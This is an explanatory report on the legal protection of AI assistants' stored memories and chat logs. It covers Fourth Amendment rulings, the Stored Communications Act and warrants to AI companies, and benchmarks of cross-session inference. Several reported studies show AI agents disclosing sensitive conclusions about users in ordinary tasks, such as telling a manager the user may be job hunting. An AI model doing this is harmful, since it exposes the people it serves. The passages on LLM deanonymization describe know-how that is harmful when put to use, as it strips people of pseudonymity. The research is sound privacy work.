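Chatrie provides no rule for combined records. If police assembled card statements, licence plate sightings and shopping records, none of which courts protected individually, a defendant would still need something like the mosaic theory to challenge the combination. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to licence plate readers. However, one appeals court had accepted that long camera surveillance might raise further concerns if police combined it with facial recognition or artificial intelligence to build a fuller picture of someone.

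In criticizing the majority, Alito noted that a single company may now sell phone plans and also handle a customer's location, payments and shopping, and that it has reasons to join the data. He thought this would make it harder to separate protected records from unprotected ones. An assistant with connected sources raises the same difficulty. If Gemini infers from a Gmail receipt and a Calendar entry that someone is having medical treatment, it is not obvious whether that inference counts as a protected record.

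### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but rejected the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test. In his view, nobody knows whether the test depends on what people do expect or what they ought to expect, and judges are badly placed to determine either. He would ask whether the police searched one of the "persons, houses, papers, and effects" named in the Fourth Amendment. He concluded that Location History was among Chatrie's effects, a word that meant personal property when the amendment was adopted. Google's terms described the data as the user's information, Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Google could use the data too, but owners can let others use their property without giving up ownership, as drivers do when they hand a valet their car keys.

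Alito replied that even if Chatrie owned the files, the police never received them. Google used them to produce a spreadsheet of where people had been, and Alito argued that nobody owns historical facts about their own movements. He suggested that if Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. The objection would apply with some force to an assistant's profile summary, since a company could hand over the summary and keep the chats. Gorsuch answered that the government also conducts a search when it makes a company go through someone's property on its behalf.

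Some commentators prefer his approach. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Chatrie and the Court's Pretzel Logic* called it cleaner and closer to the text of the amendment. A property test is attractive for an assistant's memory because it depends on facts one can check, such as whether the user can export and delete an entry. It also gives a company some power over the outcome, because the company writes the terms and builds the controls.

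Alito would have let the police obtain these records without a warrant. He thought Carpenter was different because this request covered only two hours, centred on a public place, and sought data from a feature that users did not have to turn on. He also thought the Court should not have heard the case, because the officers had almost certainly acted in good faith, so the evidence would remain admissible, and because Google had since moved Location History to users' phones and could no longer answer such warrants.

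Justice Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent about whether to hear the case. Justice Barrett joined much of the rest and added one paragraph of her own. She did not object to Carpenter or to the decision to take the case, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in this data, since it concerned movements in public and he had chosen to give it to Google.

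The majority did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, so the appeals court must now consider whether there was probable cause at each stage and whether the warrant described each search precisely enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third stages were unlawful, because the warrant gave officers no criteria for choosing whom to examine more closely. The officers had asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even then, the data showed three of the nine people they chose travelling to and from places including homes, a school and a hospital.

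Chatrie himself may not benefit from the ruling. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply.

### Information a user gives to a company

The government's second argument in Chatrie relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule about information that people hand to a business. This doctrine is the main obstacle to protecting an assistant's memory. It comes from two cases. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because anyone who reveals his affairs to another person risks that person passing them on. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Court extended this to the phone numbers a person dials.

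Carpenter made an exception for cell tower records because they reveal far more than a bank slip and because phone users do not really "share" them. In Chatrie, the government accepted the first reason but disputed the second. People had to turn Location History on, and by the government's count only about a third of Google's account holders had done so.

Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without telling them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them. She also argued more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some step beyond switching it on, including sending an email or adding an appointment to a calendar. If people gave up constitutional protection with each such step, only those who never used their phones would keep it. The U.S.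 Supreme Court therefore held that users do not share private information in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Kagan also thought that Location History belonged to the user more than tower records do. Most people do not know that tower records exist, but Google's users could correct their Location History and used it to look up a restaurant they had visited two weeks earlier or the distance they had walked. She called it a "personal journal" and compared it with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

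Memory entries fit this description well. The user can read, correct and delete them, and benefits from them later. It should not matter that the assistant wrote them, since Google's software compiled Location History automatically from Wi-Fi, GPS and other signals. A conclusion the user has never seen, such as "may be pregnant" if a system stored it outside the visible summary, is harder to call a journal entry and more like a tower record. But Carpenter protected tower records too, because of what they reveal, so the journal comparison strengthens the case for protection, but the case does not depend on it.

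It is uncertain whether courts will extend the ruling this far. The Court's stated holding covers historical phone location records. Alito assumed that Google searches, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still fall within the third-party doctrine, though he doubted that the majority had left any principled way to separate them from location data. Fallon, a lawyer who wrote about Chatrie on a data privacy blog, pointed to Commonwealth v. Kurtz, a 2025 decision in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. A search query is probably the closest older equivalent of a question typed to an assistant. However, the Pennsylvania court decided Kurtz before Chatrie and might reason differently now.

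Advocates read the decision much more broadly. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) derive a two-part test: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the person shared them so that the company could control and use them for itself. EFF, a digital rights group, expects the ruling to have broad implications for data from other phone apps. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* instead calls the ruling "narrow and incremental" and notes that the Court has still not fully explained why bank records differ from location records.

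An assistant's memory is most open to challenge under the second part of Laperruque and Ringrose's test. Kagan contrasted Location History with sharing "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". Someone who tells Claude that they have stopped drinking does want the system to use the information, so a prosecutor could say that this is a deliberate disclosure, unlike carrying a phone. The likely reply is that the user wants a computer to process the information for them, like someone typing an appointment into an online calendar, and doesn't want to inform Anthropic's staff. That reply is fairly convincing for an ordinary memory entry. It is weaker if the company lets people review chats or uses them to train its models, because the company is then using the contents for its own purposes.

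How a product shares data could also matter. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, reports on a panel of privacy lawyers who met before the Chatrie decision. The panellists argued that chats deserve at least as much protection as location data, since people use them to think about illness, belief and relationships. But they warned that a court might find a weaker expectation of privacy if the user relies on several AI agents or on plug-ins from other companies, because more businesses may then have access to the data. An assistant that uses remembered details to word its web searches, as ChatGPT can, would raise some of the same doubts.

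In early May 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that federal courts appeared not to have decided whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Chatrie has since given users a better argument that they do, but it does not decide the question.

### A statute from before the web

A federal statute may require police to get a warrant for chat logs even if the Constitution does not. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because senators feared that data held by an outside computer operator might have no constitutional protection. The Act limits when certain providers may disclose customers' data. It also sets out what the government must obtain first, from a subpoena, which an investigator can get without showing probable cause, to a search warrant.

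The Act covers providers of "electronic communication services", such as email, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Its strictest rules protect the contents of communications, defined as information about their "substance, purport, or meaning". Whether it protects chat logs therefore depends on whether an AI company is one of these providers and whether a conversation with a machine counts as a communication.

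Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and the model's replies are both contents of electronic communications. Like a hosted model, a website is a computer that people reach over a network, and courts have readily treated traffic between browsers and websites as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have also counted search queries and text entered in online forms as contents.

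Her argument seems to cover a memory entry such as "has stopped drinking alcohol", which records the substance of something the user wrote. It is less clear that it covers a guess in a profile summary, since the user never communicated the guess, though the guess arguably concerns the meaning of several messages taken together. If a court rejected that reading, the law would protect the three entries behind the pregnancy guess better than the guess itself, which would be perverse.

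The Act has other weaknesses. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel mostly agreed with Pfefferkorn's conclusion but acknowledged that a judge might read the old technical definitions differently. They also noted that the Act does not itself require courts to exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating it. Its text still lets officials get some stored contents with a court order or a subpoena if they notify the customer, but large providers have insisted on warrants since United States v. Warshak (2010). In that case, a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with their provider.

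### Warrants for chat logs

Investigators have already gone to AI companies with warrants. In September 2025, federal agents in Maine were trying to identify a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by a username. He had told an undercover agent about unrelated questions he had asked ChatGPT, including what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agents got a warrant that described the account by that prompt and ChatGPT's response. The warrant ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's name, login details, session histories and other identifying information for April 2025.

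The agent's sworn statement cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the federal government thinks the Act applies to AI companies, but she admits that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. The FBI has also obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok with a warrant to xAI, Grok's maker. That warrant is sealed, so the public cannot see what law it relied on.

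The companies' policies differ. OpenAI promises to disclose user content to American law enforcement only for a valid warrant or its equivalent. xAI asks for appropriate legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which would allow disclosure without a warrant. In a separate article on chat logs, EFF wrote that Anthropic could be more precise about its position. Companies can change these policies, so they protect users less securely than a court ruling would.

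The Maine warrant sought one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it could presumably list every account that had sent the same prompt. Lawyers call this a reverse search because officials start with a behaviour and look for the people behind it. Persistent memory might make such searches easier. Investigators would not have to guess the words a suspect typed if they could ask for every account whose memory mentions, say, abortion pills or a certain make of rifle.

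A warrant requirement would not by itself prevent reverse searches, since Chatrie left open how specific a warrant for one must be. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind the Fourth Amendment forbids. Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* reported in August 2026 that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld a magistrate's refusal to issue warrants for "tower dumps", which seek data on every phone that connected to a given cell tower. If other courts took the same view of AI companies' records, police could still get a warrant for one suspect's memory entries but not for a search through everyone's.

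Police often do not need the company to get a user's conversations. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. Without his consent, they would generally have needed a warrant under Riley. An unlocked phone may also display a memory summary, so an officer could read about the owner's past conversations without opening any of them.

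### Heppner and legal privilege

The best-known American ruling on a defendant's conversations with an AI system concerns a different protection, attorney-client privilege. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents searched his home when he was arrested in November 2025 and took about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that the prosecution could not read them because the privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice.

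Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim of privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Judge Rakoff allowed that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because under the privacy policy that users accept, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, trained on them, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The rule for "work product", material that lawyers prepare for litigation, did not protect the reports either, since Heppner had written them on his own initiative.

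The ruling did not hold that police may read chat logs without a warrant. The agents had a warrant for Heppner's home, his lawyers did not challenge it, and nobody had asked Anthropic for anything. Privilege also protects much less than the Fourth Amendment does. For example, police generally need a warrant to search a desk drawer, even if it holds only a diary that is not privileged.

Some of Rakoff's reasoning could still be used against users in a Fourth Amendment case. He quoted another New York judge's view that people lack substantial privacy interests in AI conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a company and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. This is close to the reasoning in Miller, but it is hard to reconcile with Kagan's treatment of Location History four months later. Google's users had also accepted terms allowing the company to use their data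 and share it with law enforcement, and Kagan gave those terms very little weight.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's privilege ruling flawed and argue that it would take privilege away from a defendant who had used an AI translator. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several questions Rakoff left open, including whether the result would change if the tool were not open to the public or the provider had a different privacy policy. It also notes a contrasting decision by a federal court in Michigan, in a civil case where someone without a lawyer had used ChatGPT.

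In June 2026, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer went further in protecting a user by blocking a subpoena for their ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit. She ruled that the records were legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026). That reasoning would not cover recipes or hospital appointments. The Fourth Amendment would not protect those from a private litigant either, because it restrains only the government. An employer in a lawsuit with the user from the pregnancy example could ask the court to order the user to produce the relevant memory entries, without involving the police or a warrant.

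## How much can be inferred by joining remembered facts?

To measure what a user's memory entries reveal together, researchers need a definition of cross-session inference that a person or a program can apply to a real history. Since 2025, they have used such definitions to build several tests of how well language models combine scattered facts and how often they do so without being asked.

### A definition

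Suppose H is a user's history, a set of separate records, and s is a sensitive conclusion such as "this user is pregnant". P(s) is the base rate, the probability that s is true of a user about whom nothing is known. P(s | H) is the probability of s given the whole history, and P(s | r) is the probability given a single record r. The history supports a cross-session inference if P(s | H) is high but P(s | r) is close to P(s) for every record r in H.

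What counts as a high probability depends on how the inference will be used. A 30% chance of pregnancy would not justify a diagnosis, but it could be enough to prompt a company to advertise prams or to influence a manager deciding whom to promote. The probability also depends on the reader's background knowledge. The three entries suggest a pregnancy only to a reader who knows which foods doctors warn pregnant women about. Language models learn a lot of this advice in training, so the same history may reveal more to an assistant than to most of the user's friends.

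*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version without numbers. The conclusion must be sensitive, no single source may support it with high confidence, and some combination of two or more sources must do so. The sources in the paper are the results an AI agent gets from tools such as a calendar or a bank-statement reader, but the conditions work equally well for memory entries. Other language models judge whether the sources support the conclusion. This version is easier to apply than a probability, but it requires a yes-or-no answer even when a conclusion is perhaps 40% likely.

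*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates two steps. A system first extracts facts, called "memories" in products, from a user's messages. It then derives further attributes from those facts. Cross-session inference happens at the second step, so a complete and accurate list of saved memories can still omit what the system has inferred from them.

### Three clues

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of users are pregnant and that each of the three entries is six times as likely to appear in a pregnant user's store as in anyone else's. The odds of pregnancy are 1 to 99 before considering any entries, and each independent entry multiplies them by six.

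- After one entry the odds are 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%.
- After two they are 36 to 99, or about 27%.
- After three they are 216 to 99, or about 69%.

Although the clues are equally strong, the first adds five percentage points and the last adds 42. Whichever entry comes last will therefore look like the revealing one, even if it only records a recipe preference.

The starting probability matters as much as the clues. If the system also knows the user's age and sex, and these put the starting probability at 5%, the same three entries raise it to about 92%. If the starting probability is 0.1%, they raise it to only 18%.

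Multiplying like this is correct only if the clues are independent, both among pregnant users and among everyone else, and they probably aren't. Someone taking immune-suppressing drugs may avoid alcohol, soft cheese and raw fish for the same reason, so after the first of these entries, the second raises the odds by less than a factor of six. If the second entry added nothing, the three together would give 27% instead of 69%. Correlation can also make the combination stronger evidence than the multiplication suggests, if people who are not pregnant have many separate reasons for each habit but rarely have all three habits at once.

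The result also depends on which conclusion one tests. Given the same entries, it is more probable that the user has some health reason for their diet than either specific reason, pregnancy or drug treatment.

### Why checking each entry is not enough

A filter that checks entries one at a time evaluates only P(s | r), so it would have to check entries together to catch combinations. A store of 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Adding the 200th entry creates 199 of those pairs and 19,701 of those triples.

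There are too many combinations for a person to review, but not necessarily too many for a computer. A model can read 200 short entries at once and flag what stands out, without listing the triples. This check could catch some combinations, but nobody could be sure it had caught them all.

The bigger difficulty is that when the system stores the recipe preference, the hospital appointment it could be combined with may not exist yet. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give an example where the missing information is not about the user. A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, and in another session mentions the code used to book it. Later, the user comes across a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Combined with the directory entry, the two earlier notes become a record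 of the user's counselling.

A company could repeat the check whenever the store changes, and would then have to decide what to do about any match. Deleting any one of the three entries would weaken the inference, but the user presumably wants all of them, and the entry that triggered the match is no more responsible for the inference than the other two.

### Linking records and adding up losses

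Records can be combined only if someone can tell that they concern the same person. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a postcode, birth date and sex can be enough. Massachusetts had released state employees' hospital records with these details but without names. The voter roll listed the same details alongside names, and Sweeney used it to find the governor's hospital records. She later estimated that the combination is unique for 87% of people in the United States. Although none of the three details identifies anyone alone, together they can link any two records that contain them.

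Sweeney's method needed tidy tables with matching columns. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can match accounts to people using ordinary posts. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. After removing names and links from the forum accounts, they searched for each owner among about 89,000 users. At a setting where 99% of its matches were right, their system found 45.1% of the owners, while an older matching method found 0.1%. In a second test, on people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the system found 3.1% of the users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more, at a setting where 90% of its matches were right.

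The Hacker News users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Even so, Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who post under a pseudonym. Justice Stevens used that phrase in 1989 to describe court records scattered around the country.

Every entry in an assistant's memory already belongs to one account, so no such matching is needed. Linkage still matters for a user who keeps work in one account and health in another, because the two may be easier to link than they seem. It also matters within a single account, where a name or a booking code can connect an appointment to a person.

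Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how privacy losses add up over repeated releases of data. Statistical agencies use it to publish figures about many people with random noise added. Each release has a privacy loss, ε. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a reader's odds about that person can shift by at most the same factor. If an agency publishes two results with losses ε₁ and ε₂, the combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The agency can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop publishing once that budget is used up.

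The pregnancy example has the same structure, because multiplying odds by six three times is the same as adding the logarithm of six, about 1.8, three times. But the guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on noise, and an assistant that remembered a user's diet with small random errors would be useless. Adding up what each release reveals is still useful, because it shows that a limit on each release does not limit the total. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this kind of leak the one "least addressed by per-step controls".

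Keeping the records in separate places does not fully solve the problem either. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided sensitive facts among several agents so that no agent could reveal them alone, then let an outsider question each in turn. When each agent tried to infer what the questioner wanted, less information leaked, but the agents became worse at answering harmless requests. Letting them consult each other before answering gave a better balance.

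### Inferring traits from ordinary text

Before anyone tested memory systems, researchers asked whether a model could infer personal traits from a person's collected writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer traits such as age, income, location and place of birth. One commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the person came from Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn. The best model's first guess was correct about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves, partly by inference, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers more than agreement with the facts.

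Those models are now several generations old, but the more important change since then is in the data. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to infer traits from the rest.

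The answers were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. A simpler statistical method scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the model barely improved on it for age. Easy clues may have raised the country score. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, and the filter looked for statements about identity, so it is unclear how many ordinary mentions of places remained.

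The model's errors followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and many Pakistani and Nigerian users for Americans or Britons because their English was fluent. It placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. An assistant that stored such guesses would expose some users and keep false records of others.

Only part of this fits the definition of aggregation. For gender and country, the first 5% of a history was typically enough for the model to reach the correct answer and keep it, which suggests that similar clues appear throughout a person's messages. But when the model got age right, it typically needed about 70% of the history. A single conversation can also reveal a lot. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred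 15 of 21 attributes from one exchange.

One can find out which messages an inference depends on by testing small sets of them. *GraphProfiler* (2026) prompts a model to infer one attribute of a user from a few of that user's texts, with instructions not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support a conclusion. A developer could use such a test to check whether three particular entries are enough for an inference, and whether any two of them would be enough.

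### Combining without being asked

In all of these studies, researchers told the model to profile a person. Users are more likely to ask an assistant for a packing list or an expense report, and the question is whether the answer will include sensitive conclusions they didn't ask for.

Qiao and colleagues tested this with 1,000 invented cases. In their illustration, an agent preparing a weekly expense report reads a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then writes that the user may be looking for a job in the report, which goes to the user's manager. The six models they tested, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended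 on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five.

These figures do not estimate how often this happens in real use, because the designers put a piece of the secret into every document the task required. A model had to read all the pieces to do the work. Models also did most of the judging, although a manual review of 30% of the cases agreed with them about nine times in ten. The test does show that capable models often include a conclusion in an answer that does not need it. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, four of the models still disclosed the secret in 81.4% of cases, and the best of three privacy instructions reduced that to 69.8%.

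### MemJoin

MemJoin, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the closest test so far of the problem in persistent memory. Qiao and colleagues gave models documents to read, whereas MemJoin starts with conversations, from which a memory system selects what to write down, update and retrieve.

Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases. Each consists of four or five past sessions, a later everyday task, and a secret that links the user to a sensitive service, a site and a date. In one case, the sessions together show that the user has a rent-arrears payment due at a neighbourhood centre on a certain day, and the task is to write to a lettings desk about changing a payment date. Three language models checked the cases. All three had to agree that no single session gave the secret away, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. All three also had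 to fail to recover it once one of the references connecting the sessions was broken.

Six openly available memory systems then processed the sessions in order and retrieved at most five items for the task. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers and was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. As controls, the model also answered with the full conversations, with everything in the memory store, and with no history. Each case ran three times and counted as a disclosure only if at least two of the answers linked the user to the service, the site and the date.

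| What the model received | Service, site and date all present in retrieved text | Disclosure, retrieved memory | Disclosure, whole memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full conversations | 100% | 22.9% | not applicable |
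| No history | 0% | 0% | not applicable |

The model disclosed fewer secrets with every memory system than with the full conversations. Some of this reduction came from the model not receiving the details, more than from its withholding them. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but in about 40% of runs its store was missing at least one of the three details. Mem0 and SimpleMem stored nearly everything but failed to retrieve it, and the model disclosed more when it received the whole store.

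A-Mem and MemGPT always delivered all three details, yet the model disclosed secrets at only about half the rate it did with the full conversations, or slightly more than half, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. However, with A-Mem the model also disclosed 15 secrets that it had not disclosed when it read the original conversations. A system that rewrites scattered remarks into linked notes may join some of the facts in advance.

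Yang and colleagues tested how much links between records matter by replacing shared names and code prefixes with a different label in each place. In the 207 cases where the service, site and date remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the original conversations presented as separate items. The sensitive words available to the model were the same before and after, so a filter that searches memory for such words would have missed the difference. This result, probably the most useful in the study, shows that Sweeney's point about shared identifiers also applies to assistant memory.

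### Five interventions and their costs

The cue removal was one of five interventions. Another replaced the model's instructions with stricter privacy guidance. A third masked or blurred personal details in each record, for instance by replacing names with placeholders and making dates vaguer. A fourth passed on only the top retrieved record. The last used a second, stronger model to delete forbidden passages from the finished answer, or replace the answer with a refusal if nothing useful remained. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for A-Mem and the second is for MemGPT.

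| Intervention | Disclosure | Tasks completed | Answers refusing all or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% / 11.1% | 20.1% / 18.1% | 7.2% / 10.0% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% / 5.9% | 20.2% / 20.9% | 2.6% / 18.8% |
| Masking personal details | 0% / 0% | 5.2% / 7.0% | 26.9% / 33.9% |
| Removing shared cues | 5.6% / 1.4% | 19.2% / 20.6% | 14.1% / 18.5% |
| Top record only | 0% / 0% | 13.2% / 16.0% | 9.0% / 11.6% |
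| Filtering the answer | 0% / 0.3% | 27.8% / 28.1% | 7.9% / 13.0% |

Instructions alone roughly halved disclosure with MemGPT and did almost nothing with A-Mem. Masking details and giving the model only one record both eliminated disclosure, but only because the model no longer received the three details, and it completed fewer tasks as a result.

The gain in completed tasks from filtering the answer comes from the scoring. For 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counted as complete only if it left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details turned failures into successes. On the other 204, which graders scored on content alone, average completion across the six systems fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Refusals on those tasks rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. The filter also received a list of which kinds of information the recipient was allowed to have,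 which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

Removing the shared cues that expose a secret can also remove links that a task needs. On the 204 content tasks, it roughly doubled refusals with A-Mem, from 10.1% to 19.8%, and raised them from 13.6% to 24.5% with MemGPT, even though the table shows almost no downside.

Yang and colleagues also tested a small model that other researchers had trained to share only what suits the setting. With retrieved memory, it disclosed about 1% of the secrets or less, compared with 1% to 2% for the version without that training under the same prompt. It also completed fewer of the content tasks than that version with every memory system.

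MemJoin's percentages are not reliable estimates of the rates for commercial assistants. The answers came from small open models with 3 to 31 billion weights, and none of the memory systems tested is the one in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In the main test, the models completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks with retrieved memory. The criteria for completion were strict, since the same answers averaged about 1.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, but the models' weakness still affects the disclosure results. Of the 546 answers that disclosed a full secret, only 61 completed the task. Many disclosures may have occurred because a model repeated its retrieved memories when it could not do the task.

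A better model might make fewer such mistakes, or it might be better at joining the clues. The comparison among readers is inconclusive. The larger of two Gemma models disclosed less than the smaller one, but switching on reasoning in the largest Qwen model generally increased both disclosure and task completion. Qiao and colleagues found high rates in much stronger models, which is at least a reason not to assume that greater capability will solve the problem.

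Grading is another weakness. Three language models graded all the answers, without systematic human annotation, and the same three had checked the cases. One of them also served as the output filter, so it helped to grade answers it had edited. The main measure is conservative, however. For example, an answer that said the user attends counselling did not count as a disclosure unless it gave both the clinic and the date, although most people would mind it just as much without those details.

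### What the recipient can work out

An output filter can delete a stated secret and still leave enough for the recipient to guess it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals on behalf of invented users. Some of the users' memories pointed to a condition such as diabetes or pregnancy. A second model then read only the reply and guessed the condition.

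GPT-6.1 Sol never named the condition when instructed not to overshare. But the second model's top guess was still right for at least one of five replies in 21.0% of cases, after Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate for the same users without the sensitive memories. Removing the condition's name from the stored records only reduced the rate to 20.6%. The clues to pregnancy included requests for fully cooked food, pasteurised products, non-alcoholic drinks and a seat near the toilets.

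One stored record, such as a list of insulin supplies, may be enough to reveal the condition, so the test does not isolate the effect of joining records. The prompt also told the second model to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk presumably does not do. But the replies show how three harmless entries could reveal a pregnancy to an employer without anyone writing the word "pregnant". Huang and colleagues suggest more discreet wording, such as asking whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication.

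A memory may leave traces in a model's output that are too faint for a human reader to notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that an attacker who has studied a model's outputs can sometimes tell whether a particular memory was in its input, even when the output never mentions the subject of that memory.

The recipient may also see more than one message. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines agents that research a question by combining a company's private documents with web searches. Each query may look harmless, but an observer who collects them can reconstruct confidential facts. Agents running on six open models frequently leaked information this way, and training them only to do the research better increased the leakage. A filter that approves each query separately can miss what the queries reveal together, just as one that approves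 each memory entry separately can miss what the entries reveal together.

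## How can one judge whether a remembered fact is being used where it belongs?

An ordinary assistant has no list of what each recipient may know, unlike the output filter in the MemJoin tests. It has to work out, for example, whether a manager should hear about a hospital appointment, and the answer can change from one message to the next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, describes how to make such judgements, and researchers who test language models for privacy often start from it.

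### Norms that belong to a setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, set out to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. Theories that protect secrets or private places hardly apply to street cameras and shopper cards, which record things a person has already shown to strangers. She argues that every area of life, including a public street, has norms about information. She distinguished two kinds, which Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about symptoms but not salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go from there. Breaking either kind violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

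She developed the idea in a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates it with five parameters that together describe an information flow:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "because the law requires it"

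The people in an information flow are defined by their roles, so a doctor who hears about an illness in the surgery is a different recipient from the same doctor hearing about it as a neighbour. Consent is only one possible transmission principle. A flow can therefore be wrong even if the user clicked "agree", and it can be right without anyone's consent, as when the tax authorities require people to report their earnings. Leaving out a parameter makes the judgement ambiguous, though Nissenbaum allows one to go unstated when the setting makes it clear, as in a hospital, where the subject is usually the patient.

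New technology often breaks old norms, sometimes for the better, so Nissenbaum adds a further step. She gives the established norm the benefit of the doubt, then compares it with the new practice at three levels: who gains or loses, what happens to values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for example, if patients feared that their records might reach employers, some would lie to their doctors or stay away, which would endanger other people's health as well as their own. But the same purpose of protecting health also supports telling public health officials about a contagious disease, even if the patient objects.

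### One message to a manager

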